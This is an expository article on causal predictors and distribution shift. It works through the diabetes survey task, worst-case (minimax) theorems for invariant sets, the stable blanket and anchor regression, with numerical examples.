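# Do causal predictors generalize better under real distribution shift?

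## What is a causal predictor, and what would it mean for it to generalize better?

A causal predictor is a statistical model that predicts an outcome from its causes and ignores other variables that correlate with it. Researchers are interested in such models because a machine learning model that does well on data like its training data often does worse in another state, hospital or year. Many researchers expect causal relationships to hold up better than other correlations under such changes, so they expect models built on causes to generalize better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* traces causal modelling to the biologist Sewall Wright in the 1920s.

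### The features of a diabetes survey

*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) includes the task of predicting whether an American adult has ever been diagnosed with diabetes. The data come from a telephone survey by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, with more than 400,000 interviews a year. Models are trained on respondents who identify as White and non-Hispanic, then tested on everyone else. This split imitates a real problem in medicine, where studies recruit mostly white participants and doctors then apply the findings to other patients.

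Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, sorted the 25 features of this task by their causal relation to diabetes. They counted four as causes: education, past smoking, sex and marital status. They counted six as effects, including high blood pressure, high cholesterol and stroke, because diabetes raises the risk of all three. The six also include health insurance, because the cost of treatment gives people with diabetes a reason to get covered. Another thirteen, including obesity, diet, exercise and income, are harder to classify. For example, obesity raises the risk of diabetes, but insulin therapy can also cause weight gain. They put the remaining two features, state and survey year, in none of these groups.

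A causal graph is a drawing of such judgements, with a point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to each variable it directly affects. The variables with arrows into the outcome are its direct causes, or causal parents. A feature that the outcome directly affects is anticausal. Both labels depend on which outcome is being predicted. For a task of predicting hypertension from the same survey, Nastl and Hardt list diabetes among the causes. Whether a cause is direct also depends on which other variables are in the graph. Schooling presumably affects diabetes partly through diet and weight, so adding those two variables to the graph makes part of schooling's effect indirect.

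Structural equations add a rule for each variable. In a much simplified version of the diabetes graph they would be:

- diabetes := f(education, past smoking, U)
- hypertension := g(diabetes, V)

Here U and V stand for every influence the graph leaves out, and the sign := means that the right-hand side produces the left, not the reverse. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) defines an intervention as a change to some of these equations that leaves the others alone. A drug that lowers blood pressure changes g, so in this graph it makes hypertension rarer but has no effect on diabetes, no matter how well hypertension predicts diabetes. A campaign that keeps teenagers from smoking changes the equation for smoking (not written out here), and diabetes becomes rarer too.

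The standard theory allows no loops in the graph, but obesity can both affect the diagnosis and be affected by it. Avoiding a loop would require two variables, weight before the diagnosis and weight now, and the survey includes only current weight.

The 25 features also leave out age, although the survey records it and the hypertension task uses it. A hidden confounder is an unmeasured variable that influences both the outcome and one or more features. Age is likely to act as one in a model that excludes it, because older people are more likely to have diabetes and to be widowed, and have on average had less schooling. Age may therefore explain some of the link between marital status and diabetes in these data.

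"Causal predictor" can mean two things. The causal-parent predictor is theoretical. It is the best prediction of the outcome from its true direct causes, with all of them measured. The causal-feature predictor is what people build in practice, a model trained on the measured features that someone judged to be causes. For diabetes, those features are four survey answers, which don't include age or family history. This model is usually compared with the all-features predictor, which for diabetes would be trained on all 25 features.

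### Why a mechanism should stay fixed

Schölkopf and colleagues illustrate the case for predicting from causes with the example of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland, each with a known altitude and average temperature. The two countries have different mixes of high and low stations, so their overall data look different. But the expected temperature at a given altitude should be nearly the same in both, because the same physics produces it. The best guess of altitude from temperature, however, depends on how many high stations the country has, so a rule learned in Austria will be off in Switzerland.

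The general form of this idea is the principle of independent causal mechanisms, which states that the process that turns causes into an effect neither influences nor carries information about the processes that produce the causes. If the principle holds, more smoking in a population changes how many people have diabetes but not the risk for a person with a given history. Schölkopf and colleagues also hypothesize that small changes in a distribution usually come from changes in only a few mechanisms.

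Predicting a cause from its effect is a different matter, and it is common. In Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, the example is handwriting: a person intends to write a 7, the intention produces the image, and the classifier has to work back from image to intention. The backward relation follows from Bayes' rule,

P(diabetes | hypertension) = P(hypertension | diabetes) × P(diabetes) / P(hypertension),

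and the right-hand side contains the overall frequency of diabetes. Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Say that 70% of people with diabetes have hypertension and 30% of people without it do. Where 10% of the population has diabetes, a person with hypertension has a 21% chance of having it. Where 20% has diabetes, the chance is 37%. Nothing about how diabetes affects blood pressure has changed between the two places, yet a model that learned "21%" in the first is badly wrong in the second.

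Effects do not always make a predictor fragile. The example used hypertension alone. If the model also includes all the causes of diabetes, and diabetes became more common only because those causes did, then the chance of diabetes given the causes and hypertension is the same in both populations. Including hypertension makes such a model less reliable when hypertension's own mechanism changes, for instance when doctors in the new population check blood pressure less often and so diagnose fewer cases.

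*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with skin cancer. Its graph includes causes and symptoms of the cancer, and the populations differ in skin tone, which alters one of the symptoms. The causes form an invariant set, meaning that the distribution of the outcome given those features is the same in every population considered. If a second symptom is unaffected by the change in population, adding it to the causes gives a more informative invariant set.

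The principle is more debatable outside physics. Altitude affects temperature through the atmosphere, which works the same way on both sides of a border, but education affects diabetes through jobs, food, neighbourhoods and doctors, which can differ from place to place. Nastl and Hardt point out that social scientists rarely assume causal effects are universal, and cite research showing that smaller classes improved results in Tennessee but had much less effect in California.

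### Domains and shifts

A domain is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a state, a hospital, a year or, in the diabetes task, a group of respondents. In-domain accuracy is the share of correct predictions on new examples from the training domain, and out-of-domain accuracy is the same share in a domain not used for training. The shift gap is out-of-domain accuracy minus in-domain accuracy. It is usually negative, and closer to zero is better. Gardner and colleagues measured a gap of −4.48 percentage points for a well-tuned standard model on the diabetes task.

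Most models, including most causal-feature predictors, are trained with empirical risk minimization (ERM), the ordinary method of pooling the training data and choosing the model with the smallest average error on them. ERM does not use causal knowledge, so given all 25 survey features, it will put weight on hypertension whenever that lowers the average error.

A predictor's performance in the new domain depends on what has changed. Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs changes while the outcome's dependence on them stays the same. Under outcome-conditional shift, also called concept shift or Y|X shift, the distribution of the outcome given the inputs changes. The frequency of the outcome may also change. Gardner and colleagues think that nearly every real shift mixes all of these in unknown proportions.

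The classification also depends on which features are in the data. If the new population is older but otherwise the same, the change is covariate shift when age is included, but outcome-conditional shift when it isn't, because people with the same schooling and smoking history now have more diabetes than before. This is why Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2018), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, assume covariate shift only for some subset of the features. The causal parents are such a subset as long as nothing changes the equation that determines the outcome.

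A predictor's accuracy can change between domains even when the relationship it relies on is perfectly stable. For example, suppose known causes divide people into two groups, one with a 5% risk of diabetes and one with a 40% risk. The most accurate yes-or-no prediction is "no" for everybody. If 90% of people in the old domain are in the low-risk group, that prediction is right 91.5% of the time. In a new domain split evenly between the groups, it is right 77.5% of the time. Accuracy falls by 14 points even though the risk assigned to each person is correct in both domains. Schölkopf and colleagues noted in 2012 that, with finite data, training may also favour a simple function that fits well where the training inputs were common but poorly where the new inputs are.

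### Three claims about generalizing better

"Causal predictors generalize better" can mean at least three things, and arguments on the subject often slide from one to another.

1. Smaller worst-case error. Fix a class of possible test distributions, find each model's largest expected error over the class (its worst-case risk), and prefer the model for which that number is smallest, the minimax predictor.
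2. Higher accuracy in one given new domain, the place where somebody intends to use the model.
3. A smaller drop from the old domain to the new one, that is, a shift gap closer to zero.

The theorems that favour causal predictors concern worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues proved one for predictors that use an invariant set. Such a theorem limits the error over a whole class of shifts, but the limit can be high. Kostin and colleagues describe the risk of invariant models in a new domain as bounded but not necessarily low. A worst-case guarantee therefore does not establish which model will be most accurate in a single domain, such as a hospital's own patients next year.

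The drop is the easiest of the three to misread. Here are two invented models for the diabetes task, with one old domain and two new ones:

| Model | Old domain | New domain A | Shift gap, old to A | New domain B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "no" for everyone | 88% | 87% | −1 point | 86% |
| Uses the survey answers | 92% | 89% | −3 points | 80% |

The first model is a constant predictor. Its accuracy equals the share of people without diabetes, so it changes little as long as that share changes little. Its accuracy drops less than the other model's from the old domain to A, but it is less accurate in both domains and would never detect a case of diabetes. Domain B, where we suppose clinics record hypertension differently, further separates the claims. Across the two new domains, the constant predictor has the better worst-case accuracy (86% against 80%), but the other model is still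 the better choice for anyone working in A.

Real comparisons can go wrong in the same way. When Gardner and colleagues tested methods designed for robustness, those that narrowed the gap tended to do so by scoring lower in the original domain, not higher in the new one. Ratios, like differences, leave out the original score. *CAFE* (2026) describes a system that uses approximate causal structure to construct new features from a table. Its models kept 91.4 to 95.2% of their original performance when moved from California to Texas or Ohio, or from 2014 to 2018 data, and *CAFE* presents this as support for causal guidance. But a model that keeps 90% of a score of 0.80 ends at 0.72, which is higher than the 0.665 of a model that keeps 95% of 0.70. In the same experiment, a rival method based on correlations did worse than the raw features in two of the three new settings. This result is more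 useful because it compares performance in the new domain, but it only compares ways of constructing features and doesn't show whether causes alone beat all features.

The dispute is over what to expect from causal predictors on ordinary data. *Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) still holds, for images, that robust prediction should rest on causal features. Nastl and Hardt, who tested this expectation on sixteen tabular tasks, accept the worst-case mathematics but doubt that such data meet its assumptions, and they want proponents to produce real benchmarks on which causal methods succeed. In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025), Machlanski, Riley and colleagues reply that a list of measured features is not the full set of causes, and that a non-causal relationship may well stay stable across the few domains in a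 study. Both points may be right, but they defend the causal-parent predictor, while people can actually deploy only the causal-feature predictor.

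## Why would causes be the best inputs in the worst case?

The mathematical case for the causal-parent predictor rests on a theorem about worst-case error that Rojas-Carulla and colleagues published in 2018. The theorem is about invariant sets, and it applies to causes because, under certain conditions, the direct causes of an outcome form such a set.

### The theorem

Suppose a modeller has data from several training domains and must predict an outcome Y in a test domain that has supplied no outcomes yet. Split the features into two groups: S, a candidate invariant set, and N, everything else. Write Pₖ for the distribution in training domain k and Pₜ for the distribution in the test domain. There are three assumptions:

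- A1: the outcome depends on S in the same way in all training domains, so Pⱼ(Y | S) = Pₖ(Y | S) for every pair j and k.
- A1′: this also holds in the test domain, so Pₜ(Y | S) = Pₖ(Y | S).
- A2: the dependence is linear, Y = α·S + ε, where the noise ε is independent of S and has the same distribution in every domain.

The modeller can test A1 on the training data, but not A1′, because it concerns outcomes that nobody has seen yet. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call A1′ a strong assumption, but they believe no useful result about unseen domains is possible without something like it. A1′ is still weaker than assuming covariate shift for all the features.

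Let m(S) be the average outcome given S, which under A2 is α·S. Let 𝒫 be the class of all test distributions that satisfy A1′. Apart from a technical condition on densities, nothing else about these distributions is fixed. The values of S can become more or less common, and N can have any relationship at all to S and Y. Finally, let R(f, P) be the expected squared error of a predictor f when the data come from P. The theorem is that m has the smallest worst-case risk over this class:

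max over P in 𝒫 of R(m, P) ≤ max over P in 𝒫 of R(f, P), for every linear predictor f that uses S and N.

Strictly, "max" should be the supremum, since there may be no worst distribution. An appendix to the same paper drops A2 and proves the result for all continuous predictors.

### The proof

Take any rival predictor f and any test distribution Q in the class, with density q. Now build a second distribution P from it. Keep the joint distribution of S and Y exactly as it was, but draw N separately, without regard to either of them:

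p(s, n, y) = q(s, y) · q(n)

P is also in the class, because the dependence of Y on S has not changed. But in P the features in N carry no information about the outcome, so the best possible prediction from all the features is m(S), and f can at most tie with it. The error of m is the same in P as in Q, since it depends only on S and Y. Therefore

R(f, P) ≥ R(m, P) = R(m, Q).

So for every domain in which m does badly, the class contains one in which f does at least as badly. This means the largest error of f is at least as large as the largest error of m.

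Here is an invented example. Let Y be the severity of a disease, X a cause of it, and Z a laboratory value that rises with severity:

- Y := X + ε
- Z := Y + η

X, ε and η are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The best predictor that uses both features is (X + Z)/2, with an expected squared error of 0.5. The best predictor that uses X alone has an error of 1. In the domain that the proof constructs, Z has the same spread as before but no connection to the patient, as if the laboratory had shuffled its samples. The error of (X + Z)/2 rises to 2 there, while the error of the predictor that uses X alone stays at 1.

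The whole advantage comes from the shuffled domain. Laboratories rarely shuffle all their samples, and the theorem does not establish how likely such a domain is. If the link between severity and the laboratory value weakens only a little, the model with both features can still be better.

There can also be more than one minimax predictor. In the earlier example, one group of people has a 5% risk of diabetes and another has a 40% risk. The causal-parent predictor assigns each person the right risk, and its squared error is highest, at 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, in a domain where everybody is in the high-risk group. A predictor that assigns 40% to everybody has the same worst-case error, but in a domain of only low-risk people its error is 0.17, compared with under 0.05 for the causal-parent predictor.

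### How causes become an invariant set

If all the domains come from one set of structural equations and no intervention changes the equation for Y, the parents of Y satisfy both A1 and A1′. Given the parents' values, the distribution of Y depends only on its own equation and noise, which are the same in every domain. Bühlmann (2020), in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness*, calls the proof trivial and traces the observation to the economist Trygve Haavelmo in 1943.

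Bühlmann allows the distribution of the features to change in any way between domains, as long as the change does not act directly on the outcome or alter the mechanism that leads from the features to the outcome. For the diabetes task, a state where fewer people have ever smoked meets these conditions. A state where doctors screen more people for diabetes violates them, because the survey asks whether a person has ever had a diagnosis, and more screening changes the equation for that recorded outcome even if the disease is no more common.

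Other sets of features can be invariant too, but the parents stay invariant under every intervention that does not act directly on the outcome. A modeller who knows the parents therefore does not have to know which of the other equations will change.

For linear models there is a version of the result stated in terms of coefficients. Let the class F contain every domain e that meets Bühlmann's two conditions, and write Yᵉ and Xᵉ for the outcome and features in that domain. Then

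the b that minimizes (max over e in F of E[(Yᵉ − b·Xᵉ)²]) = the causal coefficients,

where the causal coefficients are those in the outcome's own structural equation, with zeros for all features that are not parents. Meinshausen (2018), in *Causality from a Distributional Robustness Point of View*, also treats causality in terms of robustness to changes in distribution. Bühlmann finds the equation attractive because it can be read from right to left as well. It describes causal coefficients as the solution to a prediction problem, which may be easier to work with than a search for the right causal graph.

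The disease example shows why the equation holds. Consider a predictor aX + bZ and a new domain that adds a constant v to every laboratory value. If b is not zero, the squared error includes a term b²v², which grows without limit as v grows. For the predictor (X + Z)/2, a shift of 10 units raises the error from 0.5 to 25.5. A predictor with a finite worst-case error must therefore have b = 0. Its error is then (1 − a)X + ε, which extreme values of X can make arbitrarily large unless a = 1, so only the causal coefficients, a = 1 and b = 0, keep the worst-case error finite. *Causality-oriented robustness* (2023) contains the general argument for linear models. When shifts in the features have no limit, they add nothing to the error of the causal coefficients but make the worst-case error of any other coefficients infinite.

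### What changes when a cause is hidden

So far the data have included every cause of the outcome. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, work out what is left of the result when they don't. Their model has a hidden confounder, H:

- X := h(H, U)
- Y := f(X) + ξ, where ξ depends on H and on further noise

The causal function f describes how the outcome Y responds when somebody changes X and leaves H alone. It is generally not the best predictor of Y from X, because X also carries information about H. In the diabetes task, for example, being widowed is a clue to age, the missing variable.

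For any predictor g, the expected squared error in domain i splits into three parts:

Eᵢ[(Y − g(X))²] = Eᵢ[(f(X) − g(X))²] + E[ξ²] + 2·Eᵢ[ξ·(f(X) − g(X))]

The middle part is the same in every domain and is the causal function's entire error. Another function can have a lower error only if the last part is negative enough to outweigh the first, which requires using the dependence between X and H. If an intervention makes X independent of H, the last part is zero, so no function can have a lower error than the causal one in that domain. Christiansen and colleagues prove that the causal function is minimax if the class contains at least one such domain.

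Suppose X := H + U and Y := X + H, where H and U are independent with variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and predicting with it gives a mean squared error of 1. Ordinary regression finds a coefficient of 1.5, which lowers the error to 0.5. If somebody instead assigns X at random, with the same variance, the regression's error rises to 1.5, while the causal coefficient's stays at 1.

This condition is hard to meet in ordinary changes of domain. Moving a diabetes model from one state to another doesn't randomize schooling or marital status. Older people are still more likely to be widowed in the new state, so widowhood remains a useful clue to age.

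Christiansen and colleagues also prove that, for linear models, the causal function is the unique minimax solution if the interventions create unbounded variation in every direction, even if the confounding remains. Formally, the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix E[XXᵀ] must have no upper limit across the domains, so that in some domains every weighted combination of the features varies enormously. If some combination never varies much, a predictor can keep using that combination's link with H while adding only a limited amount of error.

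When neither condition holds, the causal function may not be minimax. Suppose the new domains in the example keep the influence of H and add independent variation to X with a variance of at most 2. A coefficient of 1.25 then has a worst-case error of 0.75, compared with 1 for the causal coefficient. But choosing 1.25 requires knowing that the added variance is at most 2. If it is actually 10, a coefficient of 1.25 has an error of 1.25, and the causal coefficient is better. Christiansen and colleagues prove that, in general, a minimax solution for an assumed class of interventions is at least as good in the worst case as the causal function if the real interventions fall within that class, but can be worse if they fall outside it. They also show that the mean squared difference between the two functions' predictions is at most four times the variance of ξ in any domain. In the example that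 bound is 4, which is loose compared with the causal error of 1.

The paper's strongest argument for causes is an impossibility result. Different linear models can produce identical training data but behave differently when an intervention makes X a multiple of the hidden variable. So no method can find the minimax predictor from the training data, and any coefficient other than the causal one may do arbitrarily worse than the best available. I think the main appeal of causal prediction is that it protects people who do not know what kind of shift is coming.

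The guarantee applies to the causal function, though, and ordinary training does not find that function when a confounder is hidden. In the example, empirical risk minimization on the one measured cause gives a coefficient of 1.5, while the causal coefficient is 1. A predictor trained this way on an incomplete set of causes therefore lacks both the guarantee and the accuracy of a model with more features. To estimate the causal function, a researcher needs more, such as an instrumental variable, which affects the features, is unrelated to the hidden confounder, and affects the outcome only through those features.

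### Larger and smaller invariant sets

Even when every cause is in the data, the parents may not be the best invariant set. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026) point out in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* that the 2018 theorem applies to each invariant set separately, with a different class 𝒫 for each. It applies even to the empty set. If diabetes were equally common in every domain, giving everybody the same risk would be minimax over all domains with that frequency. The theorem therefore cannot be used to choose between two invariant sets.

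Kühne and colleagues study this choice when people react to the predictor. In their example, a car insurer predicts claims from a car's colour and number of safety features, but only the safety features affect the risk. Customers who want a lower premium can install safety features, which makes a claim less likely, or choose another colour, which doesn't. If the insurer uses only causes, choosing another colour doesn't lower the premium.

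But the insurer can sometimes do better than by using the parents alone. The stable blanket is an invariant set that, like the larger set in the skin cancer example, can also include effects of the outcome, provided they are neither open to manipulation nor downstream of an effect that is. Kühne and colleagues prove that, for two common classes of customer objectives, a predictor based on the stable blanket is never worse for the insurer than one based on the parents. They also give conditions under which the stable-blanket predictor has the smallest worst-case risk of all predictors, and show by example that this result can fail without them. The parents are thus the cautious choice for someone who thinks any effect of the outcome might change, but knowing that a particular effect is stable is a reason to include it.

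However, adding stable information to a predictor does not always improve its worst case. In *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) divide the features into stable ones, whose own mechanisms stay the same across domains, and mutable ones, whose mechanisms change. Their predictors use stable features and treat the mutable ones as if somebody had set their values from outside, which removes the influence of the changing mechanisms. Liu and colleagues prove that the predictor with all the stable features is minimax among these predictors if the outcome has no direct arrow into any variable downstream of a mutable effect, and show that it can fail to be minimax otherwise.

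The following invented case has the same structure as their counterexample. A disease affects 10% of patients. Doctors may give a drug, and their policy for doing so differs between hospitals. There is also a blood test, which depends on both the disease and the drug in the same way everywhere. Without the drug, the test is positive for every sick patient and for one in nine healthy ones. With the drug, the result is a coin flip. A predictor that treats the drug as if it had been assigned from outside gives these risks:

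| Drug | Test | Predicted risk of disease |
|---|---|---|
| No | Positive | 50% |
| No | Negative | 0% |
| Yes | Either | 10% |

In a hospital that gives the drug to every sick patient and to nobody else, every sick patient gets a predicted risk of 10%, and one in nine healthy patients gets 50%. The expected squared error is 0.106. A predictor that ignores the test and assigns 10% to everybody has an error of 0.09 in every hospital. Since nothing in the example causes the disease, that constant is also the causal-parent predictor.

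Liu and colleagues propose estimating the worst-case risk of each candidate subset and choosing the subset with the lowest. They tested this on two simulated datasets and on data from patients in an Alzheimer's study. For the patients, the task was to predict a score for daily functioning, mostly from the volumes of brain regions. They split the patients into seven age groups, trained on four and tested on the other three. The table gives the largest mean squared error in any test domain, averaged over repeated runs. Invariant causal prediction is a method that searches for the parents.

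| Method | Simulation 1 | Simulation 2 | Alzheimer's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features, ordinary training | 1.336 | 1.861 | 1.399 |
| Invariant causal prediction | 1.855 | 2.331 | 1.176 |
| Subset with smallest estimated worst-case risk | 0.926 | 1.079 | 0.890 |

Invariant causal prediction, which searches for the causal parents, had lower worst-case error than ordinary training on the Alzheimer's data but higher worst-case error in both simulations. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the simulated shifts were finite and the method can miss true causes, since it keeps only the features that appear in every set it accepts as invariant. But it does show that a method that tries to approximate the causal-parent predictor can fall well short of it.

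### What the theorem needs

The worst-case argument for using a model trained on causes depends on six conditions:

1. All the parents are in the data. A missing cause does no harm if its distribution, given the measured causes, is the same in every domain, because the measured causes are then still an invariant set. If that distribution changes, A1′ can fail.
2. The outcome's mechanism is unchanged, including its noise and the way people record the outcome. Kennerberg and Wit (2023), in *Optimal worst-risk minimization in structural equation models with random coefficients*, allow shifts that also act on the outcome, and the predictor that is optimal for their class of shifts need not be the causal one.
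3. The modeller has identified the parents correctly. Leaving out a parent violates condition 1, and mistaking an effect for a parent makes the predictor depend on a relationship that may break.
4. The shifts are large enough. The class of possible test domains must include some that make the other features useless, or that push the features arbitrarily far. Under milder shifts, effects and proxies may still improve the predictions.
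5. The goal is a small worst-case error. Someone who cares about one particular domain, or about the average over many, needs a different argument.
6. There are enough data. The theorem compares exact averages, as if the training data were unlimited, and a real model has to estimate them. The data must also cover the values that the causes take in the new domain, unless the modeller knows the shape of the relationship, as A2 assumes. This pulls against condition 4, since the large shifts that favour causes are also the ones most likely to carry a model beyond its training data.

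## How large must a shift be before causes alone predict better?

The minimax theorem covers shifts of any size, but a real shift has a specific size. For linear models, a short calculation gives the size at which a predictor that uses only causes starts to predict better than one that uses all features. That size depends mostly on which features shift and how much the training domains already differed.

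### Two causes, two effects and a shift of size t

Kostin and colleagues turn their skin cancer example into equations. The outcome Y has two causes, X₁ and X₂, and two effects, X₃ and X₄:

- X₁ := U₁
- X₂ := U₂
- Y := X₁ + X₂ + V
- X₃ := Y + U₃
- X₄ := Y + U₄

The five noise terms are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. In the new domain, the equations for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each gain a constant t, while those for Y and X₄ stay the same. We consider three models, each with unlimited training data from the old domain.

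The first uses only the parents and predicts X₁ + X₂. This prediction differs from Y by V, so its expected squared error is 1 in both domains.

The second adds X₄. The difference X₄ − X₁ − X₂ equals V + U₄, where V is the part of Y that the causes don't explain and U₄ is noise. Since V and U₄ have the same variance, the best linear estimate of V is half of that difference, and the prediction becomes (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2. The prediction error is (V − U₄)/2. The shift does not enter this expression, so the error variance is 1/2 in both domains.

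The third model uses all four features. X₃ provides a second measurement of V, V + U₃, and the best guess at V is now one third of the sum of the two measurements. The prediction simplifies to (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3, with an error of 1/3 in the old domain. In the new domain, X₃ equals Y + U₃ + t, which raises every prediction by t/3 and increases the error to 1/3 + t²/9. The shifts in X₁ and X₂ don't increase the error of any of the three models, because Y shifts with its causes.

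| Features used | Error in new domain | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |
| X₁, X₂ and X₄ | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| X₁ and X₂ (the parents) | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X₁ only | 2 + t² | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 | 11.00 |

The all-features predictor falls behind the model with X₁, X₂ and X₄ when t²/9 exceeds 1/6, or t exceeds √1.5 (about 1.22 noise standard deviations). It falls behind the parents-only model when t²/9 exceeds 2/3, or t exceeds √6 (about 2.45). The second shift is large because X₃ has a standard deviation of 2 in the old domain, so its average has to move by 1.2 of its own standard deviations, beyond any change that Y explains. If X₃ were a blood pressure reading with a standard deviation of 18 points, this would be a shift of 22 points.

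The last row of the table shows what can happen when a method finds only some of the causes. Kostin and colleagues point out that invariant causal prediction, which searches for the parents, returns only X₁ when there are two training domains that differ only in X₁. The other cause, X₂, also shifts in the new domain, and a model without it cannot account for that shift. This model predicts worse than the all-features predictor at every value of t, however large the shift.

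A similar calculation works for other linear models. Start from an invariant set S and consider adding a feature Z whose average, given S, moves by t in the new domain. Let v be the variance of Z given S in the old domain, and c its covariance with Y given S. Adding Z lowers the error by c²/v, but the shift then adds (c/v)²·t². The first quantity is larger as long as

t² < v.

Including an unstable feature therefore improves prediction until the feature shifts by more than its standard deviation among cases with the same values of S. This threshold doesn't depend on how strongly the feature is linked to the outcome, because a stronger link increases the gain from including the feature and the damage from its shift in the same proportion. In the example, the variance of X₃ given the other three features is 1.5, so the crossing is at √1.5 ≈ 1.22. The crossing with the parents comes at a larger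 shift because the all-features predictor also uses X₄, which is stable.

### The stable blanket

In the table, the parents do worse than the parents plus X₄ at every t. An effect like X₄ can add information at no risk, provided that neither its own mechanism nor that of any effect of Y upstream of it changes. The best invariant set is therefore often larger than the set of parents. This is the stable blanket from the car insurance example. Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, define it in terms of the causal graph:

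1. Find the direct effects of Y whose own equations change between domains.
2. Remove them, along with everything downstream of them.
3. From the remaining features, take the smallest set that makes all the others uninformative about Y.

This set consists of the parents of Y, the direct effects of Y that remain after step 2, and the other parents of those effects. These other parents can help predict Y even if they don't cause it. For example, suppose a disease raises the concentration of some substance in urine, and drinking a lot of water lowers it. A doctor who knows how much water the patient drank can interpret a urine test better.

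Pfister and colleagues prove that, among all feature sets for which the expected outcome given the features is the same in every domain, the stable blanket predicts with the smallest average squared error. They assume that there is no hidden confounding and that the outcome's own equation doesn't change. If the features' equations don't change either, the stable blanket is the Markov blanket, the smallest set of features that makes all the others uninformative about the outcome. If every feature's equation changes, the stable blanket contains only the outcome's direct causes.

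The definition also works for the earlier example of the drug and the blood test. Hospitals differ in how doctors decide who gets the drug, and the drug affects the test result, so step 2 removes both variables. Only the constant predictor remains, and it was the safer one.

The stable blanket is optimal only among invariant sets. At t = 1 its error is 0.50, compared with 0.44 for the all-features predictor, because its definition accounts for which equations change but not by how much. Identifying the stable blanket also requires knowing which equations will change, and this cannot be determined from old-domain data.

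### What ordinary training learns from varied domains

So far there has been one training domain. With several, ordinary regression picks up some of the same caution without any causal knowledge. Pfister and colleagues show this with a cause X₁, an outcome Y := X₁ + noise, and an effect X₂ := Y + I + noise, where I is a constant that differs between domains. The noise terms again have variance 1. Let D be the variance of I across the training domains. Regression on the pooled data gives these coefficients:

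- for the cause: (1 + D)/(2 + D)
- for the effect: 1/(2 + D)

If the domains are identical, D is 0 and both coefficients are 0.5. If D is 8, they are 0.9 and 0.1, close to the causal solution of 1 and 0. Pfister and colleagues prove more generally that, in linear models, the coefficient of every feature outside the stable blanket goes to zero as the shifts between training domains grow.

This means the shift must be larger before the causal predictor does better. The causal predictor's error here is 1, and the pooled regression's error is lower as long as t² < 2 + 2D, where t is the new domain's distance from the average training domain. With identical training domains (D = 0), the limit is t = 1.41. With D = 8 it is 4.24, which is 1.5 times the training domains' standard deviation of 2.83. A new domain about as far from the average as the training domains are will usually fall within the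 limit. Pfister and colleagues accordingly recommend enforcing stability when the training shifts are weaker than the shift in the new domain.

### Anchor regression

A modeller who expects moderately large shifts may want a compromise between ordinary regression and the causal solution. Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) propose a method in *Anchor regression* with an adjustable parameter that moves between the two. They argue that arbitrarily large shifts are rare in practice, and that requiring exact invariance sacrifices too much accuracy under ordinary conditions.

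The method needs an anchor, a variable that may influence the others but that none of them influences, such as the time period, the location or the experimental batch. Take the simplest case, in which the anchor is the domain label and all variables have an overall mean of zero. For a coefficient vector b, let r = Y − b·X be the prediction error for one case, and let r̄ be the average of r in that case's domain. Anchor regression chooses the b that minimizes

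E[(r − r̄)²] + γ·E[r̄²].

The first term measures errors within domains. The second measures how far the model is off for whole domains, and γ sets the penalty for that. Computing the solution is easy: multiply each domain's averages by √γ, leave the deviations from those averages alone, and run ordinary regression on the result. (For a numerical anchor, r̄ is the best linear prediction of r from the anchor.)

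At γ = 0 the method adjusts for the domain and ignores differences between domain averages. At γ = 1 it is ordinary regression. As γ grows, it approaches the instrumental-variable solution, which equals the causal coefficients if the anchor is a valid instrumental variable. *Distributional robustness of K-class estimators and the PULSE* (Jakobsen and Peters, 2022) likewise describes ordinary regression and the causal coefficients as two ends of a spectrum, each optimal for its own class of test distributions.

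Rothenhäusler and colleagues' main theorem is that the objective above equals, in a linear model, the largest expected squared error over a class of shifts. These shifts are in the directions in which the training domains differed, and are up to √γ times as strong as those seen in training. Choosing γ = 5 therefore protects against shifts up to about 2.2 times as large. The theorem holds even if the anchor acts directly on the outcome or on a hidden confounder, although in that case there may be no value of γ that gives the causal coefficients.

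Their main example has a hidden confounder H and two training domains, A = −1 and A = 1:

- X := A + H + noise
- Y := X + 2H + noise

H and the noise terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient is 1, and working through the objective gives an anchor coefficient of 1 + 2/(2 + γ). In the new domain, a constant t takes the place of A. The equations give these errors:

| Method | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
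|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusting for domain (γ = 0) | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 7.00 | 12.00 | 19.00 |
| Ordinary regression (γ = 1) | 1.67 | 3.22 | 3.67 | 5.00 | 7.22 | 10.33 |
| Anchor regression (γ = 5) | 1.29 | 4.02 | 4.10 | 4.35 | 4.76 | 5.33 |
| Causal coefficient (γ → ∞) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

Ordinary regression predicts better than the causal coefficient until t = 2, twice as far out as either training domain. Anchor regression with γ = 5 predicts better until t = 3.46. For any shift of known size, some finite γ does better than the causal coefficient. But nobody knows the size in advance, and if γ is too small, the error still grows with t².

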